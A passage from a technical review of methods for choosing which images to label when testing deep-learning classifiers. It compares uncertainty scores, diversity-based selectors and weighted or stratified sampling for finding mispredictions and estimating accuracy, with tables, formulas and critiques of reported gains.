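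The researchers also ran a significance test on 18 comparisons, from six network-dataset pairs at three budgets, and found that DeepGD beat ATS, the Gini score and MaxP. These comparisons aren't independent, because each pair appears three times. In the six comparisons with 100 labels, DeepGD leads MaxP every time, though by only about half a fault on Fashion-MNIST. That is just enough for significance, with a p-value of 0.03. DeepGD's lead over MaxP is probably real, but it is small, and part of it may arise because DeepGD and the fault count both use VGG-16 features.

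### Well-trained networks

Undertraining probably helped random sampling in that comparison and may have hurt the uncertainty scores. The MNIST networks in the study by Zhang and colleagues are much more accurate. The table gives the numbers of mispredictions and misprediction clusters found, averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels (a mean budget of 125).

| Network | Errors in pool | Random: mispredictions | Gini: mispredictions | DSA: mispredictions | Random: clusters | Gini: clusters | DSA: clusters |
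|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 514 | 6.8 | 68.8 | 45.3 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 7.5 |
| LeNet-4 | 321 | 4.5 | 62.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| LeNet-5 | 132 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |

On LeNet-5, random sampling would find np = 1.65 mispredictions on average, and the Gini score found about 31 times as many. A perfect selector would have averaged only 103.5, because the pool runs out of errors at the two larger budgets. The Gini score found half of that number and DSA found 58%. Both methods beat random sampling by a much larger multiple than methods did in the DeepGD evaluation, mainly because errors are so rare on LeNet-5. The Gini score's absolute gain over random sampling was larger on LeNet-1, at about 62 mispredictions, than on LeNet-5, at about 50.

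Across all 22 classification settings, DSA found 105 mispredictions on average, compared with 59 for the Gini score and 15.6 for random sampling. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend DSA for finding faults in classifiers at any budget.

That recommendation needs caution, because DSA does far better here than in other studies. In the DeepGD evaluation it averaged 30%, behind the Gini score's 42%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, its largest wins come from data other than images. On four pools of ordinary film reviews, where the classifiers get 12% to 15% wrong, between 93% and 99% of the reviews that DSA chose were mispredictions. A review has only two possible classes, so a tester could have corrected nearly all of them without labels by switching the predicted class. It would be surprising if a distance measure could identify errors that well.

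One possible cause is that the implementation searches for neighbours using the input's true class instead of its predicted class, which would leak the labels into the selection. The published results don't show whether this happened, but anyone could check the public code. On the seven MNIST pools, DSA found 86 mispredictions on average and the Gini score found 70, but both found about 12 clusters. So even if DSA's results are correct, its extra mispredictions didn't reveal more distinct faults.

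### Simple scores against newer methods

The strong results for MaxP in the DeepGD evaluation are consistent with two earlier studies, by Weiss and Tonella in 2022 and by Bao and colleagues in 2023, which found that simple uncertainty scores rival more complex methods.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared eight fault-finding methods with random sampling on ten networks. The budget was 10% of the pool, or about 1,000 images, which is larger than the budgets in the other experiments. Each method's score was the number of mispredictions it found, divided by the smaller of the budget and the number of mispredictions in the pool. Random sampling averaged 14%, ATS 67%, the Gini score 69% and MaxP 70%. Only the Gini score and MaxP were among the top three methods on all ten networks.

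Two of the more complex methods did much worse. PRIMA averaged 55%. It repeatedly alters the images and the network, and trains a model to rank images by how their predictions change. TestRank averaged 25%. It builds a graph of the distances between images and trains a neural network on it.

MCP's performance depends heavily on the number of classes. It did well on datasets with ten classes, scoring 91% on a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 15%, compared with 14% for random sampling and 65% for MaxP. With 100 classes, MCP has 9,900 possible groups, so a budget of 1,000 can't cover them and it chooses almost at random.

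Papers that introduce a method usually report that it clearly beats the alternatives, but the advantage doesn't always hold in other tests. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*, proposed NSS, which makes a slightly altered copy of each image, for example by rotating or blurring it. It then selects the images whose alteration most changes the activations of the network's most sensitive neurons. In their test on MNIST with LeNet-1, the network misclassified 81.8% of the images that NSS selected at a budget of 5% of the pool, which they report as 20% above the other methods.

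Three years later, Li and colleagues included NSS in their evaluation of DuFP. They scored each method by the average percentage of fault detection (APFD), which measures how early mispredictions appear when a method ranks the whole pool. A random order scores 50 on average. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, NSS scored 53.4, compared with 77.2 for the Gini score. The two studies used different pools and networks, and Huang and colleagues built their pools from altered images, which may favour a method based on alterations. But on Li and colleagues' corrupted CIFAR-10 images, NSS still scored at most 53.5, while the Gini score reached 70.1.

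Li and colleagues also found that recent methods did not consistently beat classical uncertainty scores. DATIS, one of the stronger methods, scored 75.7 on CIFAR-10 without its step for removing redundant images, slightly below the Gini score.

### What the 2026 selectors add

DuFP had a higher APFD than the Gini score on all four ordinary image pools, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.1 on SVHN and 0.5 on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The highest possible APFD on the CIFAR-10 pool is 90.2, because nearly a fifth of the images are mispredictions and they can't all come first. DuFP therefore closed about an eighth of the gap between the Gini score and a perfect ranking on that pool. APFD covers the whole ranking, so it is only a rough guide to results in the first 100 images.

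Liu and colleagues measured early results more directly, using a score called RAUC-500. It is the area under the curve of total mispredictions found after each of the first 500 labels, divided by the area for a perfect ranking, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Their networks are well trained, with accuracies between 89.4% and 99.2% on these two datasets.

| Dataset and network | Random | SETS | Gini score | NCIP |
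|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 0.022 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.757 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.056 | 0.444 | 0.720 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.367 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0.092 | 0.503 | 0.630 | 0.621 |

NCIP, the paper's own method, beat the Gini score by 0.02 to 0.05 on three networks and lost by 0.01 on the fourth. Random sampling scored below 0.1 on all four. NCIP needs versions of the network saved during training.

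SETS, which balances uncertainty against variety, did clearly worse than the Gini score. This is to be expected when methods are judged by how many mispredictions they find, because a method that rejects near copies of a likely error will often replace them with images that are less likely to be errors. SETS might do better on a count of distinct faults. Liu and colleagues counted the distinct fault types that the methods found. On CIFAR-100, with one network and a budget of 500 labels, NCIP found 374 types, 4% more than the 360 found by DeepGini, the strongest rival.

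*CAFD* reports the largest margin for a 2026 method, an average improvement of 18.3% in fault detection rate over its baselines. If that figure is relative, a rate of 40% would become about 47%. The baselines are the Gini score, MaxP, the margin, DATIS and RTS, which sets aside images that look like noise. At budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the pool, the gain over the second-best method was 10% to 19%. A larger gain is plausible because CAFD trains on the classifier's training images and labels, which gives it more information than the uncertainty scores have. But the group that developed DeepGD also wrote this paper, and nobody else has yet reproduced the result.

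*CAFD* excludes DeepGD from its comparison because an earlier study found that DeepGD scaled poorly to ImageNet. The evaluations of NCIP and DuFP don't include DeepGD either, so they can't show whether these newer methods beat it.

### Correct but uncertain images

All of these comparisons use pools in which uncertainty is a good guide to errors. Hu and colleagues built pools in which it is not, to see how much worse the methods would perform.

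The researchers first generated images that the classifier gets right but is unsure about. A genetic algorithm altered the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of ordinary images, within limits meant to preserve what the picture shows. For the ten-class datasets, it stopped when the prediction was still correct, the largest probability was at most 0.5 and the two largest probabilities differed by at most 0.01. The researchers then added one of these images to the pool for each label the tester had, which for CIFAR-10 meant 1,000 planted images among 10,000 ordinary ones.

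They also built a pool with the opposite problem by adding the same number of images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. For the ten-class datasets, high confidence meant that the classifier's largest class probability was above 0.95. The table gives the averages over all ten networks.

| Method | Ordinary pool | With correct but uncertain images | With confident errors | Planted confident errors found |
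|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14% | 13% | 18% | 9% |
| MaxP | 70% | 9% | 45% | 0% |
| Gini score | 69% | 14% | 45% | 0% |
| DSA | 61% | 16% | 18% | 9% |
| MCP | 47% | 21% | 41% | 5% |
| Dropout | 64% | 26% | 42% | 1% |
| PRIMA | 55% | 30% | 26% | 7% |
| ATS | 67% | 39% | 44% | 1% |

The planted images, which were correctly classified but uncertain, hardly affected random sampling because they made up only about 9% of the pool. MaxP fell from 70% to 9%, below random sampling, and the Gini score fell to the level of random sampling. The planted images are more uncertain than almost any natural error, so a ranking by uncertainty puts them first and uses most of the labelling budget on them.

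ATS still outperformed random sampling by three to one. The planted images have almost identical outputs, with two classes near the same probability. Once ATS has chosen a few for a given pair of classes, the others add little new coverage, so it selects different images. Selecting for variety made no real difference to the mispredictions found on ordinary pools (67% for ATS and 69% for the Gini score), but it mattered a great deal with the planted images. Protection against a misleading signal may therefore be a better reason to use a diverse method than the few extra faults it finds on a clean benchmark.

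The experiment is a worst case by design. The genetic algorithm optimised the same quantities that MaxP and the margin measure, and the number of planted images equalled the labelling budget. A tester with 100 labels would waste all of them only if the pool contained roughly 100 such images. Natural images with two nearly equal probabilities also differ from the planted ones, because the classifier gets many of them wrong. If its probabilities were accurate, it would misclassify about half the images whose largest probability is 0.5. A tester would still be wise to check the first batch of labels, because if hardly any of the most uncertain images are mispredicted, uncertainty is not finding faults and the remaining labels are better used another way.

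### Confident errors

The uncertainty scores MaxP and Gini found none of the planted confident errors, as their formulas imply. Random sampling found 9% of them, the same as the share of the pool it labelled. But both scores still found the natural errors near the class boundaries, so on average they led random sampling by 45% to 18%.

The Gini score lost its lead over random sampling on one network, the LeNet-5 trained on MNIST. This network made only 113 natural errors on the original pool, and the researchers added 1,000 confident errors. The Gini score found about 110 errors, nearly all the natural ones and none of the added ones, while random sampling found about 100, drawn from both kinds. The Gini score kept its lead on the MNIST LeNet-1, which made 193 natural errors (18% to 11%), and on the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, which made 861 (46% to 17%). Random sampling therefore catches up only when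 confident errors greatly outnumber uncertain ones.

DSA did no better than random sampling on this pool. Hu and colleagues suggest that the planted images changed its map of distances, but DSA compares each image with the training set, so adding images to the pool can't change the scores of the others. On VGG-16, DSA found about 350 of the natural errors in the original pool. After the images were planted, it selected only about 100 of them, which left some 900 places for the same ordinary images as before. Those should have included most of the 350 errors, yet DSA's total fell to about 170. An error in the experiment seems more likely than a real sensitivity to planted images.

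Because DSA's result is doubtful, the experiment leaves open whether methods that look inside the network can find confident errors. It does confirm that methods using only the output probabilities miss these errors, however they rank the inputs. Random sampling can find them, which is a good reason to spend part of any labelling budget on it.

### Corrupted, attacked and unfamiliar images

Hu and colleagues designed their pools to defeat the methods. A more common problem is data shift, because deployed classifiers often receive images that differ from their training set. Zhang and colleagues tested LeNet-5 on four shifted MNIST pools. In three, half the images were ordinary and half were corrupted, adversarial or taken from EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters. The fourth contained only ordinary digits, but about 34% were zeros, while 7s, 8s and 9s made up only about 2%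 each.

| Pool | Error rate | Random: mispredictions | Gini: mispredictions | DSA: mispredictions | Random: clusters | Gini: clusters | DSA: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 7.9% | 14.3 | 76.8 | 115.0 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Adversarial | 49.9% | 61.3 | 118.3 | 125.0 | 11.3 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| EMNIST | 7.2% | 9.5 | 69.0 | 119.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Changed digit frequencies | 1.0% | 1.8 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 11.0 |

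The Gini score kept a large advantage over random sampling on three of the pools. On the adversarial pool, half of the images are misclassified, so no method can find more than about twice as many faults as random sampling. The Gini score nearly reached that limit.

Random sampling most clearly beat an adaptive method on the adversarial pool, where it found more distinct faults than DSA. DSA selected only mispredicted images, but they fell into just 6.8 clusters on average, while the 61 mispredictions from random sampling covered 11.3. DSA probably gave its highest scores to attacked images that were all alike.

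Uncertainty scores look worse in the results of Li and colleagues. Li's team corrupted images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and also built pools of half ordinary and half adversarial images, using five kinds of attack. The table shows APFD, for which a random order scores 50.

| Pool | Gini score | ATS | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 77.2 | 67.1 | 78.8 |
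| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 70.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 49.6 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 83.7 | 69.3 | 87.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 54.8 | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 51.6 | 56.3 | 66.8 |

On the adversarial CIFAR-10 pool, ranking by the Gini score was no better than a random order. Part of the drop in APFD occurs because the highest possible APFD falls as the error rate rises. If 60% of a pool is mispredicted, even a perfect ranking scores only 70. The rest is probably due to confident errors again, since an attack can push an image so far past a class boundary that the classifier predicts the wrong class with high confidence. DuFP, which also measures how far an image lies from the training images of its predicted class, did somewhat better on CIFAR-10 and much better on Fashion-MNIST.

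These scores cover the whole ranking, and the results differ for the first few hundred labels. Liu and colleagues combined images from four kinds of attack into one pool for each network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the Gini score reached a RAUC-500 of 0.942, compared with 0.686 for random sampling. Over the full ranking, the gap narrowed to 0.836 for the Gini score against 0.748 for random sampling. NCIP scored 0.944 for the first 500 labels, almost the same as the Gini score, but its 0.926 over the full ranking was well above the Gini score's. The most uncertain images in an attacked pool are nearly all errors, while many confident errors rank too low for a tester with 100 labels to reach.

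## Can a chosen subset estimate accuracy better than a random one?

A set of images chosen to expose errors makes a classifier look worse than it is. If the classifier gets a share p of the pool wrong and a share q of the chosen images, an accuracy read directly off those images is too low by

bias = q − p.

Methods that find more faults have a larger q, so they estimate accuracy less well. Extra labels improve the estimate only once a method starts running out of likely errors.

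Across 22 classification settings, Zhang and colleagues found that estimated accuracy differed from true accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points for DSA and 36 for the Gini score. For LeNet-5 on the MNIST pool, the Gini score would have given an estimate of about 58%, when the true accuracy was 98.68%. DSA's average includes the film reviews, where its results look implausibly good, but its estimates were still off by 32 to 61 points on the three ordinary MNIST pools.

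The bias can also make the accuracy estimate too high. On the MNIST pool with half its images attacked, neuron coverage picked almost no attacked images, so the estimate was about 98% when the true accuracy was 50%. For someone deciding whether to release a classifier, overestimating its accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Methods designed for estimating accuracy try to make q equal p without knowing either. They choose a set that resembles the pool and use the accuracy on that set as the estimate. With these methods, each image's chance of selection is unknown, so a tester can't correct a poor choice by weighting the labels.

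### Matching the pool's activations

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* explains why resemblance should help. Divide the pool into groups of similar images. The variance of "wrong or not" then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' error rates.

With random sampling, the accuracy estimate is subject to variance both within and between groups of images. The between-group part arises because a sample may contain too many hard images by chance, and it disappears if the set has exactly the pool's mix of groups. Suppose half the pool is easy, with a 1% error rate, and half is hard, with a 33% error rate. The total variance is 0.141, of which 0.026 lies between the groups, so matching the mix reduces the labels needed for the same precision by 18%. The saving is larger when the groups separate right from wrong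 predictions more sharply.

Zenan Li and colleagues match the outputs of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer. The prediction follows directly from these outputs, and they expect them to remain informative when the classifier meets unfamiliar images and its probabilities become unreliable. Their method, cross-entropy-based sampling (CES), works as follows:

1. Divide each neuron's output range into 20 equal sections, and record the share of the pool in each section.
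2. Draw 30 images at random.
3. Draw 300 random groups of five more images, and calculate how well the set would match the pool with each group added.
4. Add the best group, and repeat from step 3 until the set has n images.

The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, averaged over the m neurons:

mismatch = −(1/m) Σ_i Σ_z P_i(z) log T_i(z),

where P_i(z) is the share of the pool for which neuron i's output falls in section z, and T_i(z) is the same share in the chosen set. It is lowest when the two shares agree everywhere.

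CES compares one neuron at a time because there are too many combinations to compare. Ten neurons with 20 sections each already allow about ten trillion combinations, and a pool of 10,000 images leaves nearly all of them empty. A set can therefore match the pool on each neuron separately and still contain the wrong combinations.

Zenan Li and colleagues call the resulting estimate unbiased, but their argument assumes that the set matches the pool exactly, which 50 images can't achieve. The mismatch also rises steeply when a section that contains pool images has almost none in the set. At small budgets CES may therefore favour images with rare activations, which could easily be harder than average. The 30 random images limit any resulting bias because they make up 60% of a 50-image set.

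The evaluation of CES consisted of 20 experiments with 35 to 180 labels, each repeated 50 times at every sample size, and compared its mean squared error with that of random sampling. If the error of CES is half that of random sampling, CES needs half as many labels for the same precision.

| Network and pool | Accuracy | Mean squared error relative to random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 93.1% | 0.59 |
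| LeNet-5, MNIST | 98.7% | 0.71 |
| LeNet-5 trained with swapped labels (three versions), MNIST | 77–80% | 0.38–0.50 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 72.7% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.47 |

The networks trained with swapped labels are close to an ideal case for CES. One learned to call every 0 an 8 and every 8 a 0. Nearly all its errors are on those two digits, which make up about a fifth of the pool, so any set with the same share of 0s and 8s as the pool gives nearly the right accuracy. Few real classifiers have errors this concentrated. The ImageNet results are better evidence because nobody introduced those errors deliberately.

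### Prototypes and outliers

PACE, short for Practical ACcuracy Estimation, uses clusters instead. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing* (2020), wanted a method that gives the same set every time and lets a tester see why it chose each image. It has four steps:

1. Take each image's outputs at the last hidden layer and group the pool with HDBSCAN, which leaves isolated images out of every cluster. If the clusters are poor, compress the features to two dimensions first.
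2. Give 80% of the labels to the clusters, in proportion to their size, and 20% to the images that belong to no cluster.
3. In each cluster, choose prototypes, the images that together best represent the whole cluster. An algorithm called MMD-critic finds them by comparing the two distributions.
4. Among the unclustered images, start with the one that fits the clusters least, then keep adding the image farthest from those already chosen, as in adaptive random testing.

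PACE's 80/20 split of labels between clustered and unclustered images can bias the estimate. Suppose 5% of the pool is unclustered and the classifier gets 40% of those images wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. The true error rate is 11.5%. Because PACE gives the unclustered images 20% of the labels, its set would have an error rate of about 16%, even if the images it chose from each group matched that group's error rate. That 4.5-point bias is larger than the 3.2-point standard error of an estimate from 100 random labels. Choosing prototypes probably lowers the estimated error rate, because typical images tend to be easy. How well the two effects cancel will differ from pool to pool.

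Chen and colleagues compared PACE with random sampling and CES on 24 pairs of network and pool, at 14 budgets from 50 to 180 labels. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

| Network and pool | Random, 50 labels | CES, 50 labels | PACE, 50 labels | Random, 100 labels | CES, 100 labels | PACE, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1.42 | 1.23 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
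| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 0.08 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 4.18 | 4.28 | 2.67 | 2.34 | 2.66 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.23 | 6.58 | 3.98 | 5.54 | 4.63 | 0.65 |
| Average of all 24 pairs | 4.80 | 4.41 | 2.30 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 1.59 |

PACE had the lowest error in 295 of the 336 combinations of pair and budget, and its average error was about half that of random sampling.

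### One run against fifty

The columns in that table measure different things. Chen and colleagues ran random sampling and CES 50 times and reported the root mean squared error. They ran PACE once, because it always returns the same set, and reported the size of that single error.

Even if PACE were just another random sample, its single error would be smaller than random sampling's root mean squared error about 68% of the time, and about 20% smaller on average. A like-for-like comparison therefore reduces the reported 51% improvement to about 40%. That is still more than luck would explain, since PACE beat random sampling on 22 of the 24 pairs with 50 labels, and a method no better than random sampling would be expected to win about 16.

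The individual entries are much less reliable. VGG-16 is 96.07% accurate, so PACE could reach its very low error of 0.08 on that network by choosing a set of 50 inputs with two mispredictions. About 28% of random samples of 50 also contain exactly two.

PACE's advantage on ResNet-50 at 50 labels, an error of 3.98 points against 7.23 for random sampling, is also less reliable than it looks. PACE's error on that network was 0.65 at 100 labels, 3.75 at 120 and 3.79 at 180, where random sampling's was 3.86. An error of 3.98 is impossible with exactly 50 images, because the network's accuracy on the pool is 68.27% and the nearest possible errors are 3.73 and 4.27. It fits 36 correct predictions out of 56. PACE probably rounds up the number of images it takes from some clusters, which gave it about 12% more labels than random sampling in this comparison.

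Tuning may have helped too. Chen and colleagues tested their default settings, an 80/20 split and a reduction to two dimensions, on the same 24 pairs they used for the main comparison, and both did well there. An evaluation on new pairs would show how much of the 40% remains.

Because PACE runs the same way every time, it gives the tester one accuracy estimate and no indication of how far off it might be. With a random sample, the tester can calculate a standard error from the labels.

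### The 2026 comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested CES, PACE, DeepReduce and DeepEST, four methods designed for estimating accuracy. The table compares the average error of these methods, random sampling and the two diversity measures over the 22 classification settings. The averages for CES, PACE and DeepReduce come from the paper's results for each setting.

| Method | Average error, in points |
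|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1.97 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| CES | 3.3 |
| PACE | 3.6 |
| DeepReduce | 7.9 |
| DeepEST | 22.7 |

DeepEST deliberately oversamples images the classifier is likely to get wrong, so its accuracy estimate needs weights to correct for that. Zhang and colleagues appear to leave the weights out, since they calculate accuracy directly from the selected images, so their result isn't a fair measure of the method.

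They credit diversity with the most accurate estimates, but a simpler reading is that the two diversity measures behaved like random sampling. The expected average error for random sampling is about 2.2 points, based on the standard-error formula and the accuracy on each of the 22 pools. Its actual error was 1.97 points, so it was slightly lucky, and the two diversity measures did almost exactly as well as a random sample should. With three runs per budget, a gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance.

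Four settings, one with attacked Android apps and three with film reviews, account for more than half of PACE's total error. Its estimates there were off by 9 to 12 points. Over the other 18 settings its error averaged about 2.1 points, compared with 1.9 for random sampling. So on most pools it was not much worse than random sampling, but it did not show the 40% improvement either. On one pool of ordinary film reviews, its error was 3.4 points with 50 to 200 labels and still 3.2 with 500 to 1,000, which suggests a bias.

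### Why the studies disagree

All three studies use nearly the same budgets, so budget can't explain why they disagree. Differences in the data explain part of the disagreement, since 15 of the 22 settings are text or Android apps, on which nobody had tuned CES or PACE. But the studies also disagree when they test on the same images.

The three ordinary LeNets in Zhang and colleagues' study have the same MNIST accuracies, to two decimal places, as those in Chen and colleagues' earlier study, and are probably the same networks. On LeNet-5, PACE's error averaged about 0.5 points in the earlier study and 1.18 in the later one. On LeNet-4, it averaged about 0.8 and 1.75. A random sample should average about 0.9 on LeNet-5 and 1.4 on LeNet-4, so PACE did better than that in the earlier study and worse in the later one. It still slightly beat random sampling on LeNet-5 in the later study, because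 the random samples there averaged 1.28. Zhang and colleagues also list PACE among the methods that involve chance and averaged it over three runs, but the original selects the same set every time, so their version must differ from it somewhere.

The results for CES also conflict. Both studies tested it on LeNet-5 with a pool of half ordinary and half attacked digits, though the mix of attacks differed. Chen and colleagues found an error of 7.4 points at 50 labels and 3.2 at 180, slightly better than random sampling. Zhang and colleagues found an average error of 22.2 points, compared with 4.0 for random sampling. A difference that large more likely comes from the code or its settings than from the choice of attacks. Without this pool, CES averages 2.4 points over the remaining settings, still worse than random sampling's 1.9.

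Chen and colleagues used the code that Zenan Li and colleagues released, but could not reproduce the claim that CES halves the number of labels needed. Over their 24 pairs, CES had an 8% lower error than random sampling at 50 labels, equivalent to needing about a sixth fewer labels, and no advantage at 100. On the LeNet-5 trained with 0s and 8s swapped, the error of CES fell only from 3.8 to 3.5 points between 50 and 180 labels, while that of random sampling fell from 4.5 to 2.8. Zenan Li and colleagues had reported that CES had half the mean squared error of random sampling on the same network, and that its gain held steady up to 2,500 labels in a supplementary experiment.

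The favourable results for CES and PACE come from the papers that introduced them, and each shrank or vanished when another group ran the method. Both methods may well reduce estimation error on some image pools, but a tester cannot tell beforehand which ones.

Some methods estimate accuracy without labels from the pool. *Aries* (2022) does this, and its estimates were off by 0.03 to 2.60 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with images altered in 13 ways. It beat methods that select and label images in 96 of 128 comparisons. Its worst error is about the standard error of an estimate from 200 random labels on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. A tester could calculate such an estimate before labelling any images, then use a random sample to check it.

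## Can uneven sampling be corrected by weighting?

Some methods, unlike PACE and CES, draw images at random with known but unequal probabilities. They oversample images that the classifier is likely to get wrong, then weight each labelled image by the inverse of its selection probability.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, report the largest gains from such weighting. On MNIST with 100 labels, their method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's, so random sampling would need about 900 labels to match it. On CIFAR-10 with 200 labels, random sampling's mean squared error was only about 1.7 times as large as their method's.

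### The weighted estimate

Let q_i be the probability that a draw picks image i, and let z_i be 1 if the classifier gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The tester draws n images, labels them, and calculates

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ z_i / (N q_i),

where the sum runs over the labelled images. The weight of an image is 1/(N q_i). In random sampling q_i is 1/N, so every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to k/n. If a method makes an image ten times as likely to come up, a misprediction on it counts as a tenth of an error.

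The estimate is unbiased, because the expected value of one term, summed over the whole pool, is

Σ q_i × z_i / (N q_i) = (1/N) × Σ z_i = K/N = p.

The probabilities cancel, so this holds for any choice of q_i that gives every misprediction some chance of selection. The formula assumes sampling with replacement, which makes little difference when n is much smaller than N.

### How far to favour likely errors

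A poor choice of probabilities causes no bias but can greatly increase the variance. Suppose that, as far as anyone can tell before labelling, image i has a probability e_i of being a misprediction. The variance per label, which the tester divides by n to get the variance of the estimate, is then

(1/N²) × Σ e_i / q_i − p².

The probabilities q_i must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. The sum is smallest when e_i / q_i² is the same for every image, which gives

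q_i proportional to √e_i.

An image with a 25% chance of error should therefore be five times as likely to come up as one with a 1% chance.

Drawing images in proportion to e_i itself is no better than random sampling, because e_i / q_i then equals Np for every image and the variance per label is p − p² under both methods. The tester finds many more errors, but the rare errors on confident images have such large weights that they cancel the benefit.

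Kossen and colleagues describe a related rule that Sawade and colleagues derived in 2010 for an estimate that divides by the sum of the weights. For accuracy, the rule makes q_i proportional to √(e_i(1 − 2p) + p²), which is close to √e_i but gives confident images a slightly larger chance of being sampled.

### Stratified sampling and optimum allocation

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and fixes the number of labels for each. If stratum g holds a share w_g of the pool and the tester finds k_g mispredictions among its n_g labels, the estimate is

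estimated error rate = Σ w_g × k_g / n_g.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. Optimum allocation, also called Neyman allocation, makes n_g proportional to w_g × √(p_g(1 − p_g)), where p_g is the stratum's error rate. It gives more labels to large strata and to strata where the error rate is near 50%.

Suppose 90% of the pool is an easy group and the other 10% is a hard group. If the classifier gets 2% of the easy group and 50% of the hard group wrong, its overall error rate is 6.8%.

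| Method | Share of labels in the hard group | Variance per label | Standard error with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10% | 0.063 | 2.5 points |
| Weighted, proportional to error probability | 74% | 0.063 | 2.5 points |
| Weighted, proportional to its square root | 36% | 0.035 | 1.9 points |
| Stratified, proportional allocation | 10% | 0.043 | 2.1 points |
| Stratified, optimum allocation | 28% | 0.031 | 1.8 points |

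Optimum allocation halves the variance, so 100 labels give about the same precision as 205 random ones. It does better than weighting by the square root because it fixes the number of labels in each group, which would otherwise depend partly on chance.

With 100 labels, it assigns 72 to the easy group and 28 to the hard one. If the tester finds one error in the easy group and 14 in the hard group, the estimated error rate is 0.9 × 1/72 + 0.1 × 14/28, or 6.25%. The unweighted error rate among the labelled images would be 15%.

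Optimum allocation requires error rates that the tester doesn't have yet, and a bad guess can make the estimate less precise than random sampling would. Giving the hard group 90% of the labels would raise the variance per label to 0.16, two and a half times that of random sampling. Proportional allocation requires no such guess and does at least as well as random sampling, apart from small rounding effects.

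### Stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, two Amazon researchers, designed their method for monitoring a deployed classifier when all the labels arrive in one batch. It divides the pool into strata, for example by predicted class, and gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, it draws images with probability proportional to s^α, where s for the image classifiers is usually one minus the largest class probability, and then weights the results. Setting α to 0.5 gives the square-root rule, with s in place of the error probability.

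They tested it on a small MNIST network with 99.01% accuracy and a small CIFAR-10 network with 81.17%, each with a pool of 10,000 images. They simulated each design 250 to 1,000 times. The table shows the efficiency relative to random sampling on MNIST, with predicted classes as the strata.

| Labels | Stratified sampling only | Importance sampling, α = 0.25 | Stratified importance sampling, α = 0.25 | Stratified importance sampling, α = 0.5 | Adaptive importance sampling |
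|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 10.3 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.8 | 9.3 | not tested | 12.8 |

The factor of nine comes from the weaker exponent. With the square-root rule, the factor at 100 labels was 14. The typical error fell from 1.0 point with random sampling to 0.26, which is small enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

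Adaptive importance sampling updates its sampling probabilities as labels arrive. It did better than the α = 0.25 version at every budget, including 100 labels, but worse than the α = 0.5 version at all six budgets where both ran. Most of the gain came from weighting, because stratifying by predicted class had no effect on its own.

The gains on CIFAR-10 were much smaller. The table uses α = 0.5.

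| Labels | Importance sampling | Stratified importance sampling, by brightness | Stratified importance sampling, by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.12 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 1.66 |

At 200 labels, the typical error was 2.2 points with brightness strata and 2.8 with random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro note that plain importance sampling did slightly better than their method at 750 labels, but the gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.2 on each figure. The version with predicted classes beat both.

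The gains for 1,000 labels are probably too high for all three methods, because the simulated mean squared error for random sampling was 0.000188, while the formula p(1 − p)/n gives 0.000153. Using the formula's value reduces the gains to between 1.2 and 1.4.

The condition Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give for adding strata to do no worse than plain importance sampling isn't sufficient in general, because their proof confuses an image's weight within its stratum with its weight in the whole pool. In the two-group example above, with the groups as strata, the condition holds, but the stratified method has a variance of 0.043 per label, compared with 0.035 for plain importance sampling. Proportional allocation gives the hard group too few labels, only 10%. The simulations don't depend on this theorem.

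### Why MNIST gains more

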